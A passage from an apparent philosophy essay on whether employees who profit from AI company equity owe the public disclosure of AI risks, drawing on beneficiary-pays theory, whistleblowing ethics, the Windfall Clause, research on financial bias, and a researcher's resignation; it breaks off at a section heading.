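Goodin and Barry also think that giving up a wrongful gain matters in its own right, whether or not the victim needs the money. Butt disagrees. Suppose a researcher hands her shares back to the company, so that the other shareholders each own slightly more of it. Goodin and Barry could say that she has at least stopped holding a wrongful gain. On Butt's view, she has done nothing that she owed, because no victim is better off.

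### The Windfall Clause

The AI proposal closest to a duty to pay applies to companies. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI firms commit in advance to donating part of any profits too large to earn without an economically transformative breakthrough. The donated share would rise as the firm's profits grew relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

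In their example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. The table shows how much the firm would owe.

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Rate | The firm's profits in this band | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | none |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
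| Above 10% | 50% | none | none |

The total is about $488 billion a year, but a firm that signed in 2019 would probably never have earned so much. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost of signing at about $649 million, assuming a 1% chance of success and discounting future payments at 10% a year. They compare the clause to stock options, which also cost a company little when it grants them but can become worth billions if the company succeeds.

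The reasons given for the clause are mostly economic. It is meant to support people who lose their jobs to automation, limit inequality and keep society stable. Another reason given is that a few firms shouldn't keep all the profits when "humanity at large will have borne the risk", which is close to the argument from profit.

The clause has a weakness as a response to that risk, however, because it pays out only if the technology succeeds. If a catastrophe comes first, the firm may have no windfall to share. The threshold is also very high. World output is now above $110 trillion a year, so a firm would owe nothing until its annual profit passed about $110 billion. OpenAI's annualized revenue in November 2026 was less than half that.

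O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxing windfall profits might be better, but thought individual firms would be easier to persuade than political majorities. In June 2026, Anthropic raised related ideas for government policy, listing basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity sharing among the ways to spread revenue if AI caused unprecedented unemployment (Fortune, 2026). These proposals differ from a company binding itself to donate its profits.

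### Can founders and staff settle the debt by giving?

All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026). In January 2026 *Forbes* estimated that each founder was worth $3.7 billion. On that estimate, the pledges totaled about $20.7 billion and would have left each founder with $740 million. Both figures should now be much higher, since Anthropic's value has risen several times over. Dario Amodei also said that employees had pledged billions of dollars' worth of shares to charity and that the company was matching their donations (Fortune, 2026).

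A pledge does not guarantee a gift. Fore notes the criticism that most signatories of the Giving Pledge, a similar promise by billionaires, have not yet followed through. Giving away shares also does not eliminate the gain, because the charity that receives them then profits when the price rises.

Amodei's stated reason for giving was the danger of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The pledge is therefore mainly a response to inequality. Someone who fears dying in an AI catastrophe has a different complaint.

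The case of Jones, the hospital visitor whom scientists accidentally exposed to radiation, suggests that money could not answer that complaint. Suppose the scientists never tell her but give a large sum to a cancer charity. The gift might save many lives, but they would still owe Jones the truth, because without it she would not know to get regular check-ups and could not confront them.

A donor who paid for research that made AI safer would do better than the scientists, because the research would also protect people who had never heard of the danger. But the donor would still have decided for everyone which remedy to try and how much risk to leave.

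Amodei did not treat giving as a substitute for warning. He announced the pledges in "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay largely about the dangers of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) lists massive job losses among the essay's warnings and describes his concern about systems that could autonomously build biological agents or weapons. He also wrote, in a passage that the blog *soup of numbers and operations* reproduces, that those at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". Donating shares gives away wealth, and telling people about a danger gives away a little power because they can then demand a say in what the company does.

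### Leaving the company or reducing the risk

A researcher who resigns stops contributing to the risk and receives no more equity, although she normally keeps her vested shares. Her resignation may do little for the public, since the company can replace her, and if she worked on safety, it could increase the danger. The public also learns nothing about the risk if she gives only personal reasons for leaving.

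Reducing the risk helps people much more directly than disclosing it. A researcher who cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5% would have done far more for the public than a colleague who only published an estimate of that chance. If she could do only one, she should make the technology safer.

But her success would not remove the reasons for disclosure. The public would still face a 5% chance of catastrophe that it never agreed to, and outsiders couldn't tell whether her work had succeeded or she only believed it had. Of these options, only disclosure lets people judge the risk for themselves, and a researcher can usually combine it with any of the others.

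That explains why a warning is valuable. It doesn't yet explain why a person should owe one because she profits.

### People can object only if they know

One argument is that people cannot protect themselves from a risk, or object to it, unless they know about it. Since nobody could avoid a global catastrophe by going elsewhere, a warning about AI would mostly help people act together. They could vote for stricter regulation, boycott the company or ask it to slow down.

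The value of a warning depends on whether anybody acts on it. The philosopher Richard De George justifies whistleblowing by the harm it can prevent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, he thinks that whether an employee must speak also depends on how likely she is to succeed and how much she would have to sacrifice. Tyler Shultz, for example, exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, and he and his family spent hundreds of thousands of dollars dealing with its lawyers.

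On De George's view, a junior engineer whose warning would change nothing may have no duty to give it. However, people can have an interest in objecting to a risk even if they are likely to lose. Residents who fail to stop a chemical plant have still had a hearing, which they would not have had if nobody had told them about it.

The reason to disclose does not depend on money. A university scientist with the same information and no shares would have the same reason to pass it on.

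### Does silence protect the gain?

Profit matters more when a person keeps it by staying silent. In Goodin and Barry's example, the rejected applicant doesn't know that anyone cheated him. If the beneficiary burns his father's letters, he can keep the money without being asked for it.

Goodin and Barry hold that victims have an enforceable claim to the gain, but victims cannot press a claim they don't know they have. Goodin and Barry also think beneficiaries should take all reasonable measures to find out whether their gains came from a wrong, and who suffered. It would be odd to require beneficiaries to investigate and then let them hide what they found.

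Here the gain does seem to create a duty to disclose. A librarian who found the same letters would have some reason to tell the applicant, but she would not be keeping his money by staying quiet.

Applying this to AI requires two further assumptions. One is that the public has a claim to some of the researcher's gains, or at least a right to challenge the activity that produces them. Someone who agrees with Hurd that a pure risk wrongs nobody will deny that the public has a claim to the gains.

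The other assumption, that silence protects her gains, looks doubtful for general warnings. Evan Hubinger's public estimate and the warnings in Anthropic's registration document did not prevent the company's record share sale in November. One more employee saying that AI is dangerous would probably not have moved the share price.

Disclosing specific evidence could help people prevent harm. Suppose an engineer knows that a model has failed an important safety test and that the company plans to release it anyway. If she publishes the result, the company might have to delay the release and her shares might fall. If she says nothing, she protects the value of her shares while other people bear a danger that they might have prevented had they known.

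The same would be true of the company cook if he overheard the result in the canteen, because he has shares to protect even though he has no part in building the model. A researcher with the same information and no financial stake would lack this reason to speak, though he would have others.

### Davis's complicity theory

Michael Davis, a philosopher of professional ethics, bases the duty to speak on the employee's own part in a wrong. He sketched this theory in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), where he argued that the standard account did not fit what we know about real whistleblowers. He tested his alternative on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Boisjoly had opposed the 1986 launch of *Challenger*. He testified about the disaster after it had killed all seven astronauts, so his testimony could not have saved them.

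According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Davis holds that an employee must speak out when two conditions are met: she believes her firm is doing something seriously wrong, and her work will contribute to that wrong unless she publicly reveals what she knows. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes Davis's observation that whistleblowers "are generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal".

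Jing explains in *Speaking Truth to Power?* that, on this theory, complicity is wrong whatever its consequences. That makes the theory attractive in the case of AI, because a researcher could have a duty to speak even if her warning was unlikely to change anything.

Warning the public may not end a researcher's complicity. An accountant whose figures help to conceal a fraud can stop contributing to it by exposing it, since the fraud depends on secrecy. But a researcher who warns the public and then goes back to training the model contributes as much to the danger as she did before.

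An employee would have to leave or change her work to end her part in exposing people to a grave risk. But if the company's wrong is misleading people about the risk, she can withdraw from the deception by telling the truth. Davis's theory therefore supports disclosure best when a company has hidden evidence or made false claims about safety.

The theory also has gaps. It gives no duty to a researcher who sincerely thinks her company's work is justified, perhaps because its rivals would be less careful. Someone who has already left has no duty either, because the theory covers only current insiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that many people find this limit counterintuitive, since it implies that Edward Snowden and the tobacco industry's Jeffrey Wigand were not whistleblowers.

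The theory does not depend on profit. It applies equally to an engineer on a flat salary and one with equity, but not to an outside investor, however many shares she owns.

### What a researcher would have to disclose

A researcher could disclose her financial interest, her estimate of the risk and any evidence that the public lacks. The reasons for disclosing each are different.

Of the things a researcher could disclose, only her financial interest exists because she profits. If she tells a journalist that her company's models are safe, readers have a reason to want to know that she owns, say, 10,000 shares worth about $1.2 million, and that more will vest next year. Someone with no stake has no such interest to declare. The duty applies only if she makes public claims about risk, because otherwise readers have no judgement of hers to discount. Whether the declaration would help them judge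 her claims is a separate question.

Her estimate is useful only if people can tell what it means. She should name the outcome and the period, as Hubinger did, and state the conditions the estimate depends on. "A 10% chance of catastrophe" is much vaguer, since some definitions of catastrophe include purely financial losses. She should also say how confident she is, because experts with similar evidence can reach very different estimates.

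A researcher's evidence may matter more than her estimate of the risk, because other people can examine it. It could include failed safety tests, incidents the company never reported, or precautions managers skipped to meet a deadline. Releasing such evidence comes closest to whistleblowing, which usually involves non-public information. She can often state her opinion about the risk without revealing secrets.

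### What she could keep back

A duty to disclose would not require her to publish everything she knows. If a test shows a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the public may need to know that this happened, how often, and whether the company has fixed the problem. It does not need the instructions the model gave, and publishing them would increase the danger. She could give the full results to a regulator or an independent evaluator who can keep them secure.

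She should also respect other people's confidences. If a colleague tells her over dinner that he expects a catastrophe, it is up to him whether to make that public. She can still say that such fears are common at the company, if this is true and nobody could work out whom she means. Customers' private conversations with a model deserve similar protection. If she has signed a confidentiality contract, she has a further reason for caution, but a promise to an employer cannot justify staying silent about everything.

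Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, regards leaks of state secrets as a form of "political vigilantism", but thinks they can be justified when the leaker acts with suitable constraint and reveals something the public ought to know and deliberate about. An AI researcher could apply the same standard to her company's secrets. Evidence that a safeguard doesn't work would meet it, but a cheaper way to train models usually would not.

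She also needs good grounds for what she reports. Oxford University Press defines a whistleblower as someone who passes on what she "justifiably believes" to be serious wrongdoing, which rules out repeating a rumour as fact. If she has seen only one worrying test result, she should describe it as one result and say which further tests could show she is wrong.

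## Does a larger stake make the duty stronger?

Two employees of the same frontier developer can hold very different amounts of equity, depending on when they joined. If profit gives both some duty to the public, the one with more equity might seem to have the stronger duty.

A duty can be stronger in three ways. A person may owe more, she may have to make a greater sacrifice to meet the duty, or she may deserve more blame if she fails. Suppose a millionaire and a low-paid cleaner each owe a shopkeeper $100, which may be the cleaner's food budget for the week. Their debts are equal, but the cleaner has a better excuse for paying late, and the millionaire would deserve more blame for not paying at all.

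### Does she owe more?

If a beneficiary owes money, a larger gain usually means a larger debt. In *On Benefiting from Injustice*, Butt adapts a case in which a contractor paves the wrong driveway. The work cost the neighbour £500. The man who got the new driveway would not have paid that much, but he would gladly have paid £200. Butt thinks he may owe the neighbour £200, because that is what the driveway is worth to him.

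Goodin and Barry reach a similar result by changing their Harvard example. This time the son whose father bribed the admissions official struggles at Harvard, is too timid to use its opportunities, and ends up only slightly better off. The rejected applicant has lost far more. Goodin and Barry think that the son has done his duty once he hands over his small gain, and that the public could cover the rest of the applicant's loss. If Harvard had made him rich, he would owe much more, even though the bribe was the same.

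In 1993 a man stabbed the tennis player Monica Seles during a match because he wanted Steffi Graf to regain the top ranking. Barry and Wiens doubt that Graf owed Seles a different kind of duty than other players did, since they also gained from Seles's absence. But they accept that what each player owed could depend on how much she gained.

A beneficiary owes just as much when other people have gained too. In Goodin and Barry's example, ten students got into Harvard through bribes, and none of them can keep more of the gain just because the others also benefited. The same is true of an AI employee with thousands of rich colleagues. She also cannot wait for the largest shareholders to act first. *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, which defends the principle against its critics, gives the example of two people who owe compensation for damage they both helped to cause. If one refuses to pay,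 the other still has to.

A warning can't be divided in proportion to shares. Suppose two employees know that a model failed a safety test, and one owns 1,000 shares while the other owns 10,000. It would make no sense for the smaller shareholder to publish a tenth as much of the result, because the public needs the same facts from either of them.

What an employee has to disclose depends on what she knows, and the size of her stake is a poor guide to that. An engineer who joined Anthropic in 2026 and ran a safety test that a model failed has more to tell the public than someone who joined in 2024 to manage calendars, even though the calendar manager may own far more.

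A defender of the argument from profit could reply that some warnings take more work than others. A rich shareholder could pay for an independent check of her evidence, or spend a year explaining it to legislators. It seems reasonable to expect more of this work from her than from a colleague with little money. But the extra work would take more of her money or time, so it is better understood as a greater sacrifice than as a larger warning.

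### How much can the public ask her to sacrifice?

On most views, a duty to help other people requires only limited sacrifice. Butt quotes the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought we have a duty to help a person in danger if we can do so "without excessive risk or loss to oneself". On this view, the more an employee would lose by giving a warning, the weaker her duty to give it.

Barry and Wiens call a duty more "constraining" when it is harder to justify breaking it by pointing to the burden of keeping it. The duty not to seriously harm an innocent person is much more constraining than the duty to be polite. They add that how large a burden must be to excuse someone depends on what the victim stands to lose, so nobody has to give up a very large benefit to avoid sustaining a trivial wrong.

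The severity of an AI catastrophe seems to justify demanding an enormous sacrifice from an employee, but what her warning could achieve also matters, as De George's view of whistleblowing implies. An engineer with proof that a safeguard has failed should accept a greater loss than one who can only repeat a general fear.

A wealthy person can also better afford to lose her job. This is a good reason to expect more of her, but it depends on her wealth rather than on her having profited from AI development. An engineer who inherited $8.5 million could afford unemployment as easily as one who earned it in equity. On Butt's island, A had the most to spare, but B had gained from the wrong. *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* similarly treats ability to pay and benefiting as separate grounds for a duty.

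Equity also differs from an inheritance because an employee may not own it yet. Vested equity helps support her if she loses her job, but she may lose unvested equity along with the job.

### Three employees compared

A 0.001% stake in OpenAI is worth about $8.5 million at the August valuation of $852 billion. It would be worth $14 million at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company sought in September. These figures are before dilution, which reduces each holder's percentage stake when a company issues new shares.

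Imagine three OpenAI employees. Ruth has a vested holding of this size that she can sell. Owen has been promised the same holding, but none of it has vested. Grace receives only a salary. Each has $1 million in savings and a salary of $300,000, and each could have earned the same salary in a harmless job.

Suppose that all three know about a failed safety test, and that the company will dismiss anyone who publishes the result but cannot take back vested shares. Anyone dismissed will spend three months without pay before finding similar work. The figures are invented, except for the value of the equity, and exclude taxes and legal costs. The table uses the lower valuation.

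| Employee | Has before speaking | Loses by speaking | Has left | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (vested equity) | $9.5 million | $75,000 | $9.425 million | 0.8% |
| Owen (unvested equity) | $1 million, plus $8.5 million promised | $75,000 and the promised $8.5 million | $925,000 | 90% |
| Grace (salary only) | $1 million | $75,000 | $925,000 | 7.5% |

Ruth and Owen have equal stakes on paper, but Owen would lose more than 100 times as much as Ruth by speaking out. A higher valuation increases the difference. At $1.4 trillion, Ruth would lose 0.5% of her wealth and Owen would lose 94% of his. The higher share price makes it easier to demand a warning from Ruth but harder to demand one from Owen.

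Ruth's shares might also fall in value because of what she published. If they fell by a tenth, she would lose about $925,000 in all and still have almost $8.6 million.

### Two rules that disagree

Butt holds that a person who benefits from a wrong need not end up worse off than if the wrong had never occurred. This condition may limit what an employee must sacrifice. In this example, each of the three would have $1 million without the equity, so under Butt's condition the public can ask them to give up any wealth above that amount.

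A fixed-share rule would instead require people to give up some percentage of their wealth, wherever it came from. Suppose the share is 10% and Owen's promised equity counts as wealth.

| Employee | No-worse-off rule | 10% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Must speak, because she would still have far more than $1 million | Must speak, because she would lose 0.8% |
| Owen | Need not speak, because he would end up $75,000 below $1 million | Need not speak, because he would lose 90% |
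| Grace | Need not speak, because she has no gain to give up | Must speak, because she would lose 7.5% |

Grace has some duty under the 10% rule because she can bear the loss, but none under the no-worse-off rule because she never profited.

Both rules allow Owen to keep quiet, but for different reasons. Under the no-worse-off rule, his excuse is the three months without pay. Losing the $8.5 million in equity doesn't count, because it would only return him to where he would have been without it. If a whistleblower charity gave him $75,000 to cover those months, he would have to speak and lose the equity. Under the 10% rule, he could still keep quiet, because even with the charity's money he would lose about 89% of his wealth.

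The 10% rule gives a different answer if Owen's unvested equity doesn't count as his. He then has $1 million, would lose 7.5% of it by speaking, and must speak for the same reason as Grace. This way of counting has some merit because Owen's future equity resembles the promotion at the biased law firm, which Barry and Wiens think a man should refuse. He has not yet received the equity, and it would come from the activity that endangers people.

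But some unvested equity is pay for work an employee has already done. If nothing vests until the end of the first year, someone fired after eleven months loses the equity for all eleven. That is closer to losing wages than to turning down a promotion. Owen could reasonably count this part of his equity as a cost of speaking and give much less weight to the part he would have earned later.

Counting all of it would also have the strange result that a company could weaken an employee's duty to the public by promising her more unvested shares. She would owe the people at risk less because she stood to profit more. Barry and Wiens suggest a way to avoid this. If the man at the law firm knowingly accepts the promotion, they expect him to make greater sacrifices afterward to help the women the firm has wronged. Similarly, if Owen knew about the danger when he accepted his equity, he should be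 willing to sacrifice more than someone who learned of it later, because he could have foreseen that speaking up might cost him money.

Both rules have limits. The 10% figure is arbitrary, and the same percentage can be trivial for a rich person and painful for a poor one. The no-worse-off rule can be too lenient. *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* describes some white-owned businesses that had profited under apartheid in South Africa but argued that they would have done even better without it. If they were right, they would owe nothing as beneficiaries under Butt's rule, although it seems appropriate to ask them to help the victims.

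The no-worse-off rule also protects only innocent beneficiaries. Goodin and Barry hold that a wrongdoer must normally compensate her victim in full, even if this costs her far more than she gained. If building the model wrongs the public, and Owen and Grace help build it, they cannot use the rule to limit what they owe as contributors.

### What if she has built her life around the money?

People who have innocently come to depend on a gain may owe less than its full value. Common-law courts call this the "change of position" defence. Suppose a bank pays a man $50,000 by mistake. He normally has to return the money once he learns of the error. But if he honestly thought it was his and spent it, and repaying it would leave him very badly off, a court can reduce or cancel the debt.

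Barry and Wiens apply the same idea to Susan, who received a car stolen from John. If she innocently plans her life around the car, repaying its value might leave her worse off than if she had never received it. John's claim against her then weakens, and in some cases disappears.

Goodin and Barry accept the defence, but only as a reason to reduce what a beneficiary owes. They still presume that she should give up all of her gain unless she can show why she should keep some of it. They also think that losing money usually disrupts someone's life less than losing a particular thing they have organized their life around.

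An employee could have a good defence of this kind. Suppose Ruth joined the company when she had no reason to think its work was dangerous, then sold her shares and spent the money on a house for her family and long-term care for her parents. If she now had to repay $8.5 million, she would be much worse off than if she had never owned any equity.

Prior knowledge of the risk undermines the defence. Barry and Wiens say that even if Susan only suspects something is wrong with the gift, she cannot later justify keeping it by pointing to the plans she made. Someone who is suspicious can ask questions or put the money aside until she has answers. A researcher who told her friends that AI could kill everyone, and then bought a house with the proceeds of her shares, could have done the same.

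The defence can therefore cover only some of an employee's plans. If she joined in 2021 and began to worry in 2025, it can cover a house she bought in 2023, but not one she bought in 2026.

However, a researcher can know that AI is dangerous without suspecting that her equity comes from a wrong. She may sincerely believe that her company's work is justified because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead, and she could say that she made her plans in good faith. Goodin and Barry require beneficiaries to take reasonable steps to find out where their gains came from, which makes this defense harder to accept. Her justification also lets her keep the money, so she should have tested it by listening to people who had no reason to want it to be true.

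Ignorance is not enough for the defence either. *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* describes two villages that fish in the same river. For years the upstream village catches and stores large amounts of fish, with no reason to think the fish could run out. When the downstream village starts to go hungry, the upstream villagers are not to blame, but they should still share what they have stored. An employee who learns of the danger late and still holds all her shares is in a similar position. She can plead ignorance, but she has not yet changed her life in ways that would make the shares especially hard to give up.

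The defence also gives a researcher a better reason to keep her money than to stay silent. If she has already spent her gains on a house, she can warn the public and keep the house. Her plans matter only if speaking would cost her income she needs to pay for the house. If that income is unvested equity, she relied on something she had not yet received and knew she might lose.

### Does a larger holding make silence worse?

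Accepting a large holding while knowing of the risk can look like a more deliberate choice than ending up with a few shares. Butt allows that accepting a benefit may be worse than failing to give up an unsought one, just as robbing a store is worse than standing by while someone else robs it.

*The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* makes a similar distinction. In its example, a retired criminal leaves his profits in trust for his granddaughter, but his lawyer steals them. The lawyer should bear a heavier moral burden than the granddaughter would have, because he planned to exploit the money and she would only have received it.

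These cases give us reason to care about what a person knew and intended, but they offer little evidence on whether the amount matters. The lawyer would have acted just as deliberately if the trust had contained a tenth as much. Similarly, an engineer who accepts $50,000 of equity after seeing a failed safety test makes a more deliberate choice than a colleague who accepts $8.5 million without knowing about the test.

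The size of a holding also depends on luck. By November 2026, 10,000 Anthropic options from 2024 had produced a paper gain of $817,000. An employee's decision to accept them cannot become more blameworthy because investors later paid more for the company's shares. She can still deserve blame for later decisions, such as hiding a test result to protect a gain she now knows is large.

A large gain can even make silence easier to understand. If Owen says nothing because he would lose $8.5 million, he gives in to a temptation most people would feel. Staying silent to save $500 would suggest that he hardly cared about the people in danger.

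Blame seems to depend more on how easily someone could have helped. Butt quotes the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, who imagines a man sitting beside a swimming pool who could lift out a drowning child with one hand, without leaving his chair. Murphy thinks the man violates nobody's rights by doing nothing, but that decent people should shun him. Ruth would give up more by speaking than this man would by rescuing the child, but she would still have over $9 million. If she hides the failed test, she has a much weaker excuse than Owen, although their holdings are the same size.

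## Does a larger stake make a researcher less likely to warn, or less credible?

Owen, the imaginary OpenAI employee with $8.5 million in unvested equity, might hide a failed safety test because he can't face losing the money. Or he might want the money so much that he convinces himself the test doesn't matter. Either way, he has a conflict of interest, meaning his own gain could distort a judgement that other people rely on.

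A researcher's equity also affects how people judge what he says. It gives them a reason to distrust him when he says the models are safe and to take him more seriously when he says they are dangerous. A large stake could therefore make him less likely to warn the public but more convincing if he does.

### Can money change what a person believes?

Even small sums have biased people's judgement in laboratory experiments. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein reviewed a series of these experiments in "Explaining Bargaining Impasse" (1997). Pairs of participants read the same documents from a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they bargained over a settlement for a few dollars of real money. Beforehand, each privately guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for a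 close guess.

When participants knew their roles before they read the papers, those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,500 more on average than those playing the driver, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% of pairs failed to settle. People who already had a side seem to have read the evidence in its favour.

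Telling participants about the bias did not reduce it, because they expected it in their opponents and not in themselves. Asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case worked much better, and the gap in that experiment fell from about $21,800 to about $4,700.

An AI researcher is in the worse of these positions, since she usually has her equity before she sees any test results, and her stake is far larger than a few dollars. But the participants were playing opponents in a lawsuit, and nothing bad happened to them if they misread the case. A researcher has colleagues who can challenge her, and she may die if she underestimates a catastrophic risk. The experiments give good reason to expect some bias in favour of the company, but we can't estimate its size from them.

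Drug research involves sums closer to those in AI. Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared manufacturer-sponsored and independent studies of drugs and medical devices in "Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome" (2017), a review of 75 papers for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%), so if half of independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64% of the manufacturer's would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%).

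The sponsored studies looked at least as careful on standard checks, such as how they assigned patients to treatments, but their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. Lundh and colleagues therefore suspected biases that the usual checks miss. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak alternative or leave a disappointing study unpublished.

This evidence concerns who pays for a study, not how many shares each scientist owns. It applies best to the safety tests that AI companies run on their own models, where the company chooses what to test and what to publish. A researcher could run each test honestly and still contribute to a misleading published record, which is a reason to want the unpublished results as well as her opinion.

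### Stock options at companies that misreported their accounts

The closest evidence on whether equity keeps employees silent comes from research on accounting fraud. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) asked whether companies with false accounts used stock options to keep ordinary employees quiet. According to the finance publication CFO, their sample consisted of 784 shareholder actions against 663 companies.

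The misreporting companies granted ordinary employees options worth an average of 2.49% of all their shares between the start of the misreporting and its discovery, while comparable companies granted 1.62%. The misreporting companies also granted more than they did in years without violations, and Fortune (2017) put the increase during periods of alleged misreporting at 14%. Misreporting companies that granted more options were more likely to avoid allegations from whistleblowers.

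An employee with options at such a company has an obvious reason to say nothing, because exposing the false accounts would bring down the share price. But the company may have granted the options for reasons other than buying silence. A company that exaggerates its growth might also hire quickly and pay new staff in options, and many of them may have known nothing about the fraud. Richard Sloan, in his *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. The sample also leaves out frauds that never led to a lawsuit, where employees' silence may have been most effective.

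Options may also encourage employees to help make profits look better. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that when ordinary employees received more of their pay in options, their companies did more to make their profits look better. The companies did this through business decisions, which could include cutting useful spending before the end of a quarter, rather than through bookkeeping. The link was weaker at closely monitored companies. This is a correlation too, although Holderness and colleagues found that neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained it.

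A larger stake could instead make an employee more likely to report fraud early, because shareholders lose most when it grows for years before anyone stops it. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, a conference paper, presents this argument but also cites an experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) whose results suggest the opposite for stock that people can sell freely. The timing of the sale may explain much of the disagreement. Someone who can sell next month gains if the bad news comes out after she sells, while someone who must hold her shares for five years would probably prefer that it come out now.

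Anthropic's staged share sales therefore give its staff some reason to care about the company's longer-term safety record, but the fear of losing unvested shares gives them a reason not to warn the public.

The fraud evidence applies best to a researcher who knows about a specific failure that the company is hiding, because she is much like a bookkeeper who has seen the real accounts. It applies less well to general warnings about AI, which may not lower the share price at all. The AI case is worse in one respect, because a researcher has more room to believe what suits her. The danger from an AI model is often uncertain, whereas a bookkeeper who sees invented sales knows that they are wrong.

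None of this shows that AI companies pay in equity to silence anyone, since they have ordinary reasons for it, such as attracting staff and saving cash. Whether a company can use a contract to make equity depend on silence is a separate question.

### Evidence from the AI companies

No published study appears to compare how AI company employees with large and small stakes view risk. The available evidence is a handful of statements, which suggest that owning shares does not always stop people from worrying.

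Samuel Marks said that more senior people at AI developers are more concerned. Senior staff usually hold more equity, so if equity strongly reduced concern, we would expect them to be less concerned. But senior staff also know more about the models, and many of the people who founded Anthropic or joined it early did so because they were already worried. They might have been even more concerned without the equity.

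In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems, as Nolan reported. Evan Hubinger's estimate was higher, at more than 10% within a decade. Any stake he has in Anthropic has evidently not pushed his estimate below that of his profession, although one person's estimate in 2026 is a poor comparison for a survey done four years earlier.

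There is more sign of distortion in what people say publicly. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation prompted Hubinger's post, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. If he is right, some of them already have the fears they would warn about but don't fully share them with the public. Equity is one possible reason, but they might also fear ridicule or think that a calm tone persuades more people.

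Coxon also described something closer to self-serving belief. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon told Axios his colleagues' "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help them justify pushing ahead. The belief that a rival would be more reckless is convenient for anyone whose shares rise when her company stays in front, though it may also be true.

Some employees acknowledge that their financial stake could bias them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in late 2025, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic* that he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its equity lose value. He still recognized "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". His plan would make losing the money less harmful to him, but he would still be richer if the shares rose.

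### How a costly signal works

To judge whether a researcher is sincere, a listener can look at what she gives up. A costly signal is an act that people find credible because someone insincere would lose too much by doing it. The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in "Job Market Signaling" (1973). In his model, an employer can treat a degree as evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people would have to give up more to get one than it is worth to them.

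Suppose a researcher doesn't believe AI is dangerous but would pay up to $200,000 for the attention that a warning brings. He will post a warning if posting is free, but not if he has to give up $1 million in shares. A sincere researcher who thinks her warning might save lives could be willing to give up the $1 million. If everyone who warns has to give up that much, listeners can rule out researchers like the first one.

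Giving up money makes a warning more credible when an insincere person would be unlikely to give up the same amount. A $1 million sacrifice is weak evidence of sincerity from someone with $500 million, since an insincere person that rich might make it for the attention alone. This is one way a large vested fortune can make a researcher less credible, because the same loss matters less to her.

A costly signal also shows only that the speaker believes what she says, and people have given up their savings and their lives for false beliefs.

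### What Coxon gave up

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day he told Axios that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested and had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. According to Mills, Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and said that staff had to stay for six months before their stock vested.

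The press treated this as a reason to believe him. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* contrasted him with researchers who had warned about AI only after years in the job, when their shares were presumably safe. The contrast is fair, because someone who only wanted attention could have waited two months, collected the first shares and posted the same thread.

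The size of Coxon's grant is not public, so it is hard to say how much he gave up by not waiting. Anyone who resigns gives up the equity that would have vested later, so only the part he would have received in November distinguishes him from others who resign. If his grant vested evenly over four years, that part was an eighth of the grant.

He also still holds equity in OpenAI. His statement that he had nothing to gain was about Anthropic's valuation, so it doesn't show that he had no financial interest in AI. But it is hard to see how his OpenAI shares would have tempted him to exaggerate, since he criticized OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic. If anything, he stood to lose money if people acted on his warning and slowed the whole industry.

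Besides money, he could gain fame, which can lead to jobs, donations and influence. His thread had more than 115 million views within about a day. International Business Times reports that he first decided only to leave, and later concluded that the resignation itself could be useful. He was openly trying to persuade people, but that doesn't make him insincere.

His sacrifice is good evidence that he was frightened. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's conduct, because he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He worried that it would do so later. Even readers who trusted him completely would have learned only what he and his colleagues feared, because he reported no failed test or hidden incident.

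### Hubinger's agreement and a letter with 1,171 names

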